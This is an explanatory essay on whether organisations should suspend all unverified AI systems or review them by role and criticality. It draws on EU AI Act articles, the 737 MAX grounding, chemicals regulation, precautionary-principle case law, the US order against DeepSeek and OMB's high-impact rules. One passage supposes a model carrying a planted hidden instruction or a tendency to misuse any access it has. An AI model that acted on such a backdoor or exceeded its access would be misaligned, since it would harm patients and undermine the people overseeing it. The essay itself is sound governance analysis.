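# Suspending all unverified AI systems or reviewing them by role

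## What is being suspended, and what counts as verified

Organisations that make, run or regulate AI systems sometimes find that nobody has adequately checked some of them. They can stop all the unchecked systems until they have been checked, which is a blanket suspension. Or they can decide which ones to check, restrict or stop based on what each system does and how much depends on it, which is a targeted review. Suppose a hospital group learns one evening that an AI model inside forty of its tools may be faulty. One tool drafts appointment letters. Another monitors the vital signs of patients recovering from surgery and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. The rest fall somewhere in between, and the group has to decide which tools to switch off that night.

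Switching off all forty AI systems ends the exposure to the fault but also removes the alarm from the ward. People use "verified" and "suspended" loosely, so these words need fixed meanings before anyone can argue about that trade-off.

### What a check proves

Verification means testing or auditing whether a specific claim about a system is true, for a stated version, use and period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers, distinguishes verification from evaluation. It uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a system's properties, such as scoring it on a medical exam. An example of a claim that can be verified is "This version of the alarm, at these settings, catches nine in ten deteriorating patients on a surgical ward."

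In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that each verification finding should name the system's version and components, its permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate it or are affected by it, the data and outside tools that shape its output, and anything the checkers left out. They say a finding should not apply to a developer, a model family or a brand. So the hospital cannot call a tool verified on the grounds that its maker is reputable or that the same tool passed a check in a clinic with different patients.

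Checks also differ in strength. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, a team typically has a few weeks and takes most of the company's statements on trust. Such a team can find glaring faults, but it can miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model and anything the company hides. So a system is unverified if no adequate, current check supports the claim that it is safe for its present use, even if the system is in fact sound.

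The hardest part of that definition to meet is "current". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer whose tool for ranking job applicants has passed its assessment. The vendor then replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Alternatively, the vendor changes nothing, but the retailer's personnel department starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, based on attendance and performance records that the model was never trained or validated on. In both cases, the old check no longer covers the tool as the retailer uses it. A check can also become outdated when the model and task stay the same, because someone enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or reroutes some requests to another model, and the system no longer behaves as it did when tested. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration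 drift.

Schnurr's hospital example is less obvious because the check lapses on a system that nobody has changed. Four systems from different vendors are linked. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and its score feeds both a system that advises on anaesthetic doses and an alarm that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The alarm feeds a fourth system, which allocates beds. The vendor of the risk score recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the ward alarm bases its thresholds on that score, with tight thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients to spare the staff false alarms. Because the score now refers to a different population, the alarm may be receiving inputs outside the range on which its makers validated it, and it may perform worse.

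The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, probably would not require a new assessment after this update. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in hiring and many medical devices, and requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines that as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The vendor of the risk score had declared such updates in advance, so Schnurr thinks this one likely falls outside the definition. He also warns against stretching the definition, since companies might stop improving their systems to avoid new obligations, and he suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Those are fair reasons to keep the legal threshold where it is, but the ward alarm no longer has the evidence that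 supported it, so it is unverified in the ordinary sense whatever its paperwork shows.

General-purpose assistants are harder still because, as Schnurr points out, they usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline to measure a change against.

### Model, system and use

The hospital's forty tools share a model: the trained component that developers can build into many different products. A system is the model together with its instructions, filters, data sources, tools and interface. A use is the job the system does in a particular place. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a single-author proposal for licensing AI one deployment at a time, writes the distinction as a formula:

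S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

Here M is the model, D the data used to train and operate it, A the actions the system can take, H the human role, C the technical controls and shutdown mechanisms, and U the intended use. Saparning would judge each deployment S under the law of a given jurisdiction. Two of the hospital's tools can share the same M but differ in the other five terms, and changing any of the six creates a deployment that nobody has yet judged.

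A suspension can apply to a model, a system or a use. If it applies to the model, all forty tools stop unless their vendors can substitute another model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the suspension applies to one system, such as the ward alarm, the other thirty-nine tools keep running. If it applies to a use, the letter-writing tool still drafts letters, but staff may no longer ask it to summarise a patient's notes for a surgeon. Kalkar and colleagues give a similar example of a model that screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an independent check. A narrower order requires the person giving it to know more. The hospital can stop a model if it has a list of the tools that contain it, but to stop a use it needs to know what its staff do with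 each tool.

A system's role is what it decides or does in practice, including the tools and data it can reach. Role can differ from intended purpose, which in the EU AI Act is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives every employee a general assistant, and some of the personnel staff begin using it to compare job candidates. The assistant's role has grown, although the provider's documents haven't changed.

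Criticality is how much harm follows if the system fails, misbehaves or is taken away. It differs from risk, which in the Act combines the probability of harm with its severity, because it includes the harm of removing the system. The ward alarm has high criticality whether or not anyone suspects a fault, because patients can be harmed by a badly set alarm or by having none.

### Suspending, restricting, withdrawing, recalling

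Suspending a system means stopping its use for a time, after which it may return. Restricting it means leaving it running with fewer functions, users or permissions. Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal covers any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers measures meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once organisations have it.

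If a regulator withdraws the ward alarm, other hospitals can no longer buy it, but the copy on the ward keeps running. Stopping that copy requires a recall or the hospital's own decision to suspend its use. Where a tool runs on the vendor's servers, this difference can disappear in practice, because closing the service cuts off new and existing customers together. *Article 79*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, lists a national authority's provisional measures as prohibiting or restricting a system's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it. The list does not include suspending use. *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, makes suspension a duty of the organisation running the system, and Article 3 does not define the term.

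### Four choices in every policy

Any policy on unverified AI systems must specify which systems it covers, what triggers action, whether a system keeps running while it awaits a decision, and what ends the measure.

Coverage can be based on a shared component, as with the forty tools, or on role, as with the US government's category of "high-impact" AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems need independent checking by considering how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether existing oversight could be enough.

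Missing proof or a sign of danger can trigger a suspension, and European law provides for both. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, authorities can restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider fails to register it or produce its technical documents and does not correct this in the time allowed. Nobody has to show that the system hurt anyone. The EU AI Act's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024) covers systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous, and the authority must require action there too.

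The hospital must decide tonight whether to keep using the system while it waits. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. A public body that finds such a system missing from the EU's register may not use it. National authorities, by contrast, evaluate the system first. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*, they order corrections if they find non-compliance and take provisional measures if the company does not comply, so the system may stay in use in the meantime. The duties in Article 26 do not apply yet. The timetable printed with the EU AI Act's *Article 26* starts them on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, and on 2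 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 26 sets no condition for switching a suspended system back on. A policy could lift the suspension on a set date, after a repair, after a passed check or by an official's decision. Kalkar and colleagues ask for retesting after a repair, including a search for new faults it introduced. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. A policy then needs a rule for how to treat that finding, and the two main policies have different rules.

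| Choice | Blanket suspension | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Every unverified system in the class, whatever it does | Systems picked out by role and criticality |
| What triggers action | The lack of an adequate, current check | A doubt about safety, weighed against what the system does |
| While it waits | It stops | It runs, unless its role justifies stopping it |
| What ends the measure | A passed check; "insufficient evidence" keeps it off | A decision on each system; "insufficient evidence" may still leave it running, with limits |

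A policy can combine answers to the four questions from different columns. The hospital could stop all forty tools tonight and then use staged release, restoring them for some users, uses or functions before others. Or it could stop only the unverified tools that influence treatment. Article 26 also combines answers from different columns. Its coverage depends on role, its trigger is a reason to suspect risk, and its default is to stop.

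### Who can act, and what each can see

The developer can patch the model, replace it or cut off access. It knows how it trained and tested the model and is in the best position to confirm the fault, but it may know little about the ward. A company that sells access to many customers may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to monitor every downstream use, according to Schnurr. Even with few customers, it may not see how they have built the model into their work.

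There is often a vendor between the developer and the hospital, and the vendor can switch off or rebuild its own product. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, observes that a vendor may lack full information about the model inside its system. A vendor that rents the model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's maker.

The operator (the Act's "deployer") is the hospital, and it can act fastest. It has the logs, the complaints and the staff who know when an alarm came late, though Kalkar and colleagues caution that organisations often do not collect such information and rarely hold the developer's information. The buyer may be a separate body, such as a ministry that purchases for many hospitals. It can refuse a system or write disclosure and shutdown terms into the contract, but it mostly sees what the seller shows it.

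The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists regulators' powers to compel access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code, along with remote monitoring. It also says that complaints from individuals are expected to be an essential part of enforcement. What regulators know about daily use depends heavily on what operators record and report.

A developer that uses its own model internally is the maker, buyer and operator, so it could in principle see everything, while outsiders see very little. Brundage and colleagues write that developers keep internal research models and tools with broader permissions than the public product, and that an auditor might not know by default that these are in use.

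## The case for suspending every unverified system

On the first night, the hospital knows that its forty tools share a model and that the model may be faulty. It doesn't know what the fault is, which tools it affects or how badly. People who favour a blanket suspension give four reasons for switching off all the tools first and working out afterwards which ones are affected.

If a faulty tool stays on, a patient may die or thousands of medical records may leak, and no later finding can reverse that harm. Suspending the letter-writing tool for a week, if the model turns out to be sound, loses the hospital only the typing the tool would have done. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974, writing about whether to build on wild land. They argued that when one choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, waiting has value because it lets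 people act on what they learn.

The fault may also be in a model that several tools share. A tool's role indicates how much damage it could do, but not whether it contains the fault. The hospital might plan to cover for the ward alarm with a tool that flags abnormal blood results, then find that both run on the same model and fail together.

Sorting takes time too. Suppose one team can check a tool in two working days. Forty tools then take sixteen weeks, and the last one runs unchecked for nearly all of that time. The team can start with the most dangerous tools, but only if it knows what staff use each one for. The queue is just as long under a suspension, but the hospital loses a service while it waits instead of exposing patients to any fault in the tool.

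The last reason for suspension is that the makers know far more about the model than the hospital does. If tools run until someone finds a reason to stop them, a vendor with worrying test results does best by keeping quiet. Suspending tools until someone shows that they are safe removes that incentive, because the vendor then loses income by keeping quiet. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 that applied this reasoning to AI development. It called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and its signatories wanted developers to build such systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable.

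### Grounding a whole type of aircraft

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A single faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded only by ordering airlines to add instructions for handling the problem to the flight manual, and Boeing began work on a software fix. In December FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fault would cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

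China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union's did so the day after. The FAA said on 12 March that its review had found no basis for grounding the plane. But it grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes, and did not let it fly again for twenty months.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a very strong example for supporters of blanket suspension. Every MAX had the same software, so one airline's clean record was little evidence that another's planes were safe. The FAA had first tried a targeted measure that relied on an assumption about how pilots would react in an emergency. Grounding the planes gave Boeing a strong incentive to finish the repair and show regulators its work, because the planes could fly again only with an approved fix. By January 2020, Boeing put its own costs at more than $18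 billion.

But the regulators acted on two crashes and 346 deaths. The MAX had passed its certification and became unverified only when the crashes discredited that check, unlike a model that nobody has tested and that has hurt nobody. The regulators also knew exactly what they were stopping (387 aircraft at 59 airlines), and they let every other type keep flying, so most passengers could take another plane. Grounding a plane doesn't endanger anyone, but switching off a ward's alarm endangers patients unless nurses can do more rounds.

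### "No data, no market"

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which came into force in 2007, puts the burden of proof on companies before an accident happens. Before REACH, companies could keep selling any of the roughly 100,000 substances on the market in 1981, mostly without new tests, and an authority that wanted to restrict one had to show that it was dangerous. Authorities had put only about 140 of them on their priority lists for assessment. Under Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year may not make or sell it in the EU without registering it and providing information on its properties and safe use. The company pays for the tests.

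The equivalent for AI would be "no test results, no use", and supporters of suspension can fairly point out that an entire industry adapted to such a rule. The way lawmakers introduced it is less helpful to their case, because this rule, the best-known of its kind, gave products already in use in 2007 up to eleven years to comply. Companies that signalled in advance that they would register an existing substance could keep selling it until a deadline based on volume and hazard. The deadline was 2010 for the largest volumes and the most hazardous substances, 2013 for middling volumes and 2018 for the smallest.

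Registration is also much weaker than verification. The European Chemicals Agency's first check covers whether each file is complete, but not the quality of its data. The law required the agency to examine only 5 per cent of files closely until 2020, when the EU raised the figure to 20 per cent. If hospitals could switch a tool back on once its vendor submitted a test report, they would soon have forty reports and still need someone able to judge them.

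### Precaution in European law

Lawyers and philosophers usually defend such measures with the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive. Governments adopted a cautious version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. That version does not specify which measures to take.

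The EU's treaties name the precautionary principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) supplied much of the missing definition. It is guidance, not a statute, and covers the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, but it remains the clearest official list of the conditions a precaution must meet. Officials begin with the fullest scientific evaluation they can get. They then decide how much risk is acceptable, and if they act, the measure must pass several tests, which the Commission summarised in a press release at the time.

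If a health ministry ordered every hospital in the country to stop using all tools built on the suspect model, the proportionality test would require the order to fit the ministry's chosen level of protection. The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but cautioned that it is not always proportionate. The ministry would need to explain why a lesser step, such as having a nurse confirm each output, leaves too much risk.

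Under the principle of non-discrimination, officials should treat comparable cases alike and should not treat different cases alike without objective grounds. The second requirement is a problem for a blanket order, because the ministry would be treating the letter-writing tool and the ward alarm the same even though they are very different. The objective ground would have to be the model they share, so the case for the order is only as strong as the evidence that a fault in the model affects both.

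Consistency means the order should resemble measures already taken in similar cases. If the ministry has long let hospitals run other untested software for their letters, it needs to explain why it is treating these systems differently.

The Commission also asked officials to weigh the costs and benefits, financial and otherwise, of acting and of not acting. It noted that EU case law puts the protection of health above economic considerations. That principle helps the ministry answer a vendor who complains of lost sales, but not decide whether to suspend the ward alarm, because patients' health is at risk either way.

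A precaution must also be open to review. The Commission says it should last as long as the data remain incomplete and the risk seems too high for society to bear. That sets no end date, so a suspension could last for years if nobody did the missing research. This is one reason the Commission wanted officials to be able to assign someone to produce the evidence.

That last test comes closest to a stop-by-default rule, but the Commission limited it. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the burden of showing that a product is dangerous falls mostly on consumers, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. An authority taking a precautionary measure may require the producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but it must consider this case by case and cannot extend the requirement to all products. So the guidance allows a rule that keeps a defined class of AI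 systems off until their makers prove them safe, but not one that covers all AI systems regardless of what they do.

### How much evidence is enough

The leading judgment on that question is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), from September 2002. Farmers had been giving healthy animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, and that a related medicine might then stop working for them. Nobody had proved that this happened, and the EU's own committee on animal nutrition had advised that there was no immediate risk. The Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned the use anyway in 1998. Pfizer, the only maker, sued, arguing among other things that the Council had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary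 principle. The court rejected all its claims, according to the UN Environment Programme's abstract of the case.

According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, an authority does not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or that the harm would be serious. But it may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and it must first assess both the probability and the severity of harm. Within these limits, the authority decides how much risk is too much, though it may not aim for zero risk.

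For AI, this means treating two kinds of "unverified system" differently. With the first, an incident or a test has pointed to a fault in the underlying model, and nobody knows yet how far the fault spreads. An authority that stopped every tool built on that model could probably defend the order under *Pfizer*, where the judges upheld a ban based on a plausible mechanism and incomplete data. With the second, nobody has checked the system and nothing else is known against it. The lack of a check is not yet evidence of a risk, so an emergency order based on it alone looks like the conjecture that the judges ruled out.

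Lawmakers can also require approval before sale for a whole class of products, as the EU does with pesticides, so that no official has to prove anything against a particular product. Opponents of a weedkiller challenged that system in the *Blaise* case (C-616/17), the subject of *Fact or Fiction*, complaining in part that manufacturers supply the safety studies themselves. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the system in 2019, reasoning that the party seeking approval should bear the burden of proof, and that the authorities must examine the studies independently and take other reliable research into account. A stop-by-default rule for AI would also get most of its evidence from vendors, and would depend just as much on independent examiners. These tests apply to public authorities that impose the decision on others, not to the hospital when it switches off its own tool.

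### When the worst case should decide

European law permits precaution within limits, but it doesn't explain why a reasonable person would let the worst case decide. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered an explanation in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), building on John Rawls's work on justice. The decision rule he defended is maximin. For each option, find the worst outcome it could lead to, then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

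choose the action *a* that maximises min<sub>s</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* runs over the possible states of the world, such as "the model is faulty" and "the model is sound", and *u* is how good the result is. The rule ignores probabilities, which would make it absurd as a general guide to life, since it would rule out crossing a road to buy lunch. Gardiner claims that it becomes reasonable when four conditions hold together: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities; they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; the other options have outcomes that they cannot accept; and the outcomes they are considering are realistic, not merely imaginable.

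The hospital can apply this test to each tool separately. Suppose that, besides the letter-writer and the ward alarm, it has a third tool that maintains its computers and can change settings across its network.

| Gardiner's condition | Letter-writing tool | Ward alarm | Network tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Holds on the first night | Holds on the first night | Holds on the first night |
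| Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum | Holds: staff can type | Fails: without it, patients may deteriorate unseen | Holds if technicians can take over |
| Leaving it on could be unacceptable | Fails: a wrong date on a letter | Holds | Holds: it could disable the wards' computers |
| The threat is realistic | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault |

Only the network tool meets all of Gardiner's conditions, assuming the fault is realistic and there are enough technicians. Suspending the ward alarm would not guarantee a tolerable outcome, and nothing terrible is at stake with the letter-writer. Applying the conditions to each tool therefore sorts systems by role, as targeted review does.

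A supporter of blanket suspension can answer that the table wrongly treats the letter-writing tool as if it could only write letters. If the fault is a hidden instruction planted in the model, or a tendency to misuse any access it has, the worst outcome depends on what the tool can reach, and a tool that reads patients' files to address their letters can reach a good deal. The third condition could then hold for most of the forty tools. This reply is sound but limited. It makes the case for a blanket measure depend on whether a system's role limits the harm it can do, and it doesn't help with the second condition, because a worse fault doesn't make the ward alarm any easier to do without.

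The first condition also holds less well over time. On the first night, nobody can estimate the probability of a fault. After a month of tests and incident reports, the hospital will have at least a rough estimate and can start asking how likely a fault must be for suspension to be worthwhile. Gardiner's argument therefore supports an early suspension better than a long one.

### The danger in the precaution itself

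Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks the strong form of the principle defeats itself. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that most decisions carry risks on every side, so a rule against creating serious risks forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. In one of his examples, a regulator that holds back a new drug until the evidence is complete protects patients from side effects, but some patients die without the drug. He argued that people believe the principle gives them guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others. They fear what they can easily picture, neglect how improbable it is, and care more about a loss than about missing a gain.

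After a widely reported AI failure, everybody at the hospital can easily imagine the ward alarm going wrong. The patient whom a working alarm would have saved is harder to imagine, and her death won't make headlines. If precaution means avoiding possible deaths, it rules out both leaving the alarm on and turning it off, because a patient could die either way.

Per Sandin, Martin Peterson and colleagues replied to an earlier form of this criticism in *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002). They argued that a precaution that creates a new danger shows only that the decision was framed too narrowly, and that decision-makers should examine the precaution as carefully as the original threat. Sunstein could accept that and ask what remains of the principle once every option has been examined this way.

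Daniel Steel gave a fuller answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that anyone applying the principle has to state two thresholds, one for how serious the harm must be and one for how much evidence of it is enough. A precaution is consistent if the principle, applied at the same thresholds, does not also rule it out. This ends the paralysis in many cases. If the harm threshold is death and the evidence threshold is a known mechanism, stopping the letter-writing tool is consistent, since nobody has described how letters typed without it would kill patients. Stopping the ward alarm without replacing it is inconsistent, because it is well known how that kills patients. Adding nurses to the ward may make it consistent.

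Another reply is that suspension is the easier option to undo, since the hospital can lift it within the hour but can't call back leaked records. But lifting a suspension often doesn't undo its effects, because a patient may die while it is in force, just as one may die when a faulty alarm fails.

Sunstein himself favoured precaution, under an "anti-catastrophe principle", when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, as long as the precaution's own costs and risks are counted. This is close to Gardiner's position, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Neither considers lack of proof enough reason to stop everything, and the replies to Sunstein support suspension only for systems that people can do without or replace.

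### A moratorium limited to serious risk

The best-known official call to stop AI systems until they are shown to be safe fits that narrower version. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, to last until adequate safeguards were in place. In an accompanying report on privacy in the digital age, her office also asked governments to ban any application that could not be operated in line with human rights law. It asked them to stop using remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces at least until the responsible authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no serious problems of accuracy or discrimination.

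Bachelet's reasoning includes two of the four arguments for suspension. She said that assessing the risks would take time, so states should stop potentially high-risk uses in the meantime. On facial recognition, she put the burden of proof on the police, who want to use it. But campaigners who cite her call as support for suspending all unverified AI overstate what she proposed. She wanted stricter rules for higher risks, and someone has to judge a system's risk before knowing whether her moratorium covers it. The moratorium would stop systems by default, but only those in a class that officials would pick out by role.

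### The order against DeepSeek

In 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, whatever their role. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the order on 24 July under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter 26 June, but the other accounts agree on July.) According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies must stop buying the products and take them off their networks immediately, unless they obtain an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, for which the War Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal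 Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither gave any reasons.

The civilian order extends to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That could cover a good deal of software, since Mint reports that American firms such as Snowflake and Vercel use the models in their services. Suspending a whole class of systems saves agencies the work of judging each one, but they still have to find out which of the products they buy contain them. CISA's *FASCSA Order Preparation for the FCEB* (2025), a guide from the federal cybersecurity agency on preparing for such orders, tells agencies to search their inventories, look for embedded systems that their monitoring tools miss, and identify contractors and subcontractors.

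Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek has servers in China, where the state has broad powers to obtain company data. It collects personal information when users open accounts and may track their devices. Anything an official types into its applications could end up in China. The notice adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* also reports a warning about inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

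An agency had 60 days from the signing to ask for an exception. It could ask for a full exemption, an exemption for certain activities, or more time. The request had to explain why the agency needed the exception, for example because removal would stop mission-critical work, and how the agency would reduce the risk instead. CISA decides each request in writing.

The Commission's tests do not bind the US government, but they are a useful standard, and some of them resemble requirements in American law. On proportionality, the federal rules in eCFR's *General Regulations* require the council that recommends an order to discuss less intrusive measures and explain why they were not reasonably available. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so one less intrusive measure is for an agency or its contractor to run a copy on its own computers and block it from sending anything out. That would largely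 remove the worry about servers in China, though the model could still contain malware or other flaws, and the warning about its content would still apply. The research on the iPhone app would not, because people who download the model don't use the app. The order is well supported for DeepSeek's own online service. For third-party tools running on American servers, it rests on a danger that the department described as possible, which would need more support under *Pfizer*.

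The order does worst on the test of non-discrimination. CyberScoop points out that some of the stated concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones, yet DeepSeek is the only AI company named. Moonshot AI and Alibaba also offer Chinese models that have worried US officials. The federal rules forbid an order based solely on foreign ownership. The department gave other reasons, but China's laws on access to data also apply to those companies' services. The department could fairly reply that the 2018 law works through named suppliers and products, and that it had to start somewhere. The Commission wrote its guidelines partly to guard against the use of precaution as disguised protectionism, and an order that names only one of several foreign competitors invites that suspicion, whether or not it is justified.

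On 31 July, the same department issued a second order, telling civilian agencies to remove the products of Acronis, which makes backup and security software. Legal 500's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion And Removal To Civilian Agencies* (2026) reports that agencies have 180 days to do so, although the department was concerned that the software has deep access to, and control over, the systems it protects. The software with the greater access may therefore stay longer than the software covered by the first order. This may be sensible, since an agency that removes its backups before it has new ones puts its records at risk. If that was the department's reason, it set its deadlines by what each product does, as a targeted review would.

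The department's reasons all concern the danger of keeping the products, not the cost of removing them. CISA's guide acknowledges that agencies may have to pay to remove and replace a product, but the exception procedure leaves it to each agency to raise those costs. The order does better on review, since the Secretary must re-examine it within a year and every year after that, and the rules allow only changes that don't widen it. The burden of proof shifts partly to those who want to keep a product. Before any order, a company has 30 days to argue against a recommendation, and the council may withdraw it if the company has reduced the risk enough. After the order, an agency that wants to keep a tool must make the case for it. There is no test that a DeepSeek product could pass to be reinstated automatically, so the measure is closer to an open-ended ban on a supplier than to a suspension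 pending verification.

The department made all this public on 19 October, 87 days after the signing and almost a month after the window for exceptions had closed on 22 September. Agencies presumably had the order by then, since they had to carry it out, but contractors and the public had not seen the notice. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must now check for DeepSeek in anything they or their subcontractors supply to the government or use on its contracts, and report any they find within three business days. The delay was lawful, because the rules leave publication to the official who issues the order, and it was not the only one. The Acronis order was published on 30 October, a month after its own window had closed. The Commission had asked for precautions to be transparent as well as proportionate.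 If the aim was to keep government data out of China, the delay worked against it, because contractors who might have been sending data there had no public notice telling them to check for almost three months.

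## The case for reviewing systems by what they do

Suppose that five of the hospital's forty tools influence how staff treat patients, and the other thirty-five write letters, book rooms and tidy spreadsheets. The review team would need sixteen weeks to check all forty, but only two to check those five. If each tool stays off until it has been checked, the hospital loses 1,640 working days of service, added up across the tools, by switching off all forty, and 30 by switching off only the five. The other thirty-five would then keep running unchecked, some of them for months.

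Supporters of targeted review think that trade-off is worthwhile because they believe a minority of uses accounts for most of the harm AI can do. The EU's lawmakers took a similar view. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a "limited set" of uses is high-risk, even within fields such as policing and hiring. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how harm is distributed across uses well. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

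The same software can also be trivial or critical depending on where it is used. The Commission's draft describes a vessel or drone that border authorities operate at sea, with AI that can detect people. The system is not high-risk if it can use that ability only to avoid collisions, but it is high-risk if border guards use the ability to decide whom to intercept. An order that stopped every system containing the detector would treat both uses alike.

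Stopping a useful system is itself a harm, and not only in hospitals. A benefits office, for example, might have used an AI assistant to read disability claims for two years and moved half its clerks to other work. If it switches the assistant off, it has too few clerks to keep up. Claims pile up, and applicants who qualify go without money until somebody reads their files.

### A US rule that stops systems by role

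The US government has turned this reasoning into detailed rules for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued them on 3 April 2025 in a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting safety and AI affecting rights. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* expected agencies to find the new version easier because they have only one determination to make.

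A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information. A system stays in the category even if a person approves its output. But a tool can be part of a consequential process without being high-impact if officials base their decision mainly on something else.

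OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including forecasting crime, deciding who gets federal benefits, hiring and firing federal staff, and controlling the movement of robots that could seriously injure someone. If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, its ward alarm would come under the entry for patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, but the letter-writing tool would not come under any entry.

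An official who thinks that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision. But OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for what the agency does. An agency could decide that its tool merely helps, and conclude that the presumption never applied and no written explanation was required.

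For each high-impact use, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices, none of which has to be reviewed by an outside auditor. Before deployment, it tests the system under realistic conditions. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can query it and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The agency also writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and benefits, and the likely effects of using or not using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency monitors it, trains the operators, maintains human oversight, gives people a way to appeal where appropriate, and takes feedback from users and the public.

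Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

The best-developed American example of targeted review therefore includes a suspension rule, and its trigger is as strict as any supporter of blanket suspension could want. A hospital that hasn't tested its ward alarm and assessed the alarm's impact must take it off-line, even if no one has shown that it missed a patient. But the rule covers only some systems, so the hospital can run its letter-writing tool unchecked for as long as it likes.

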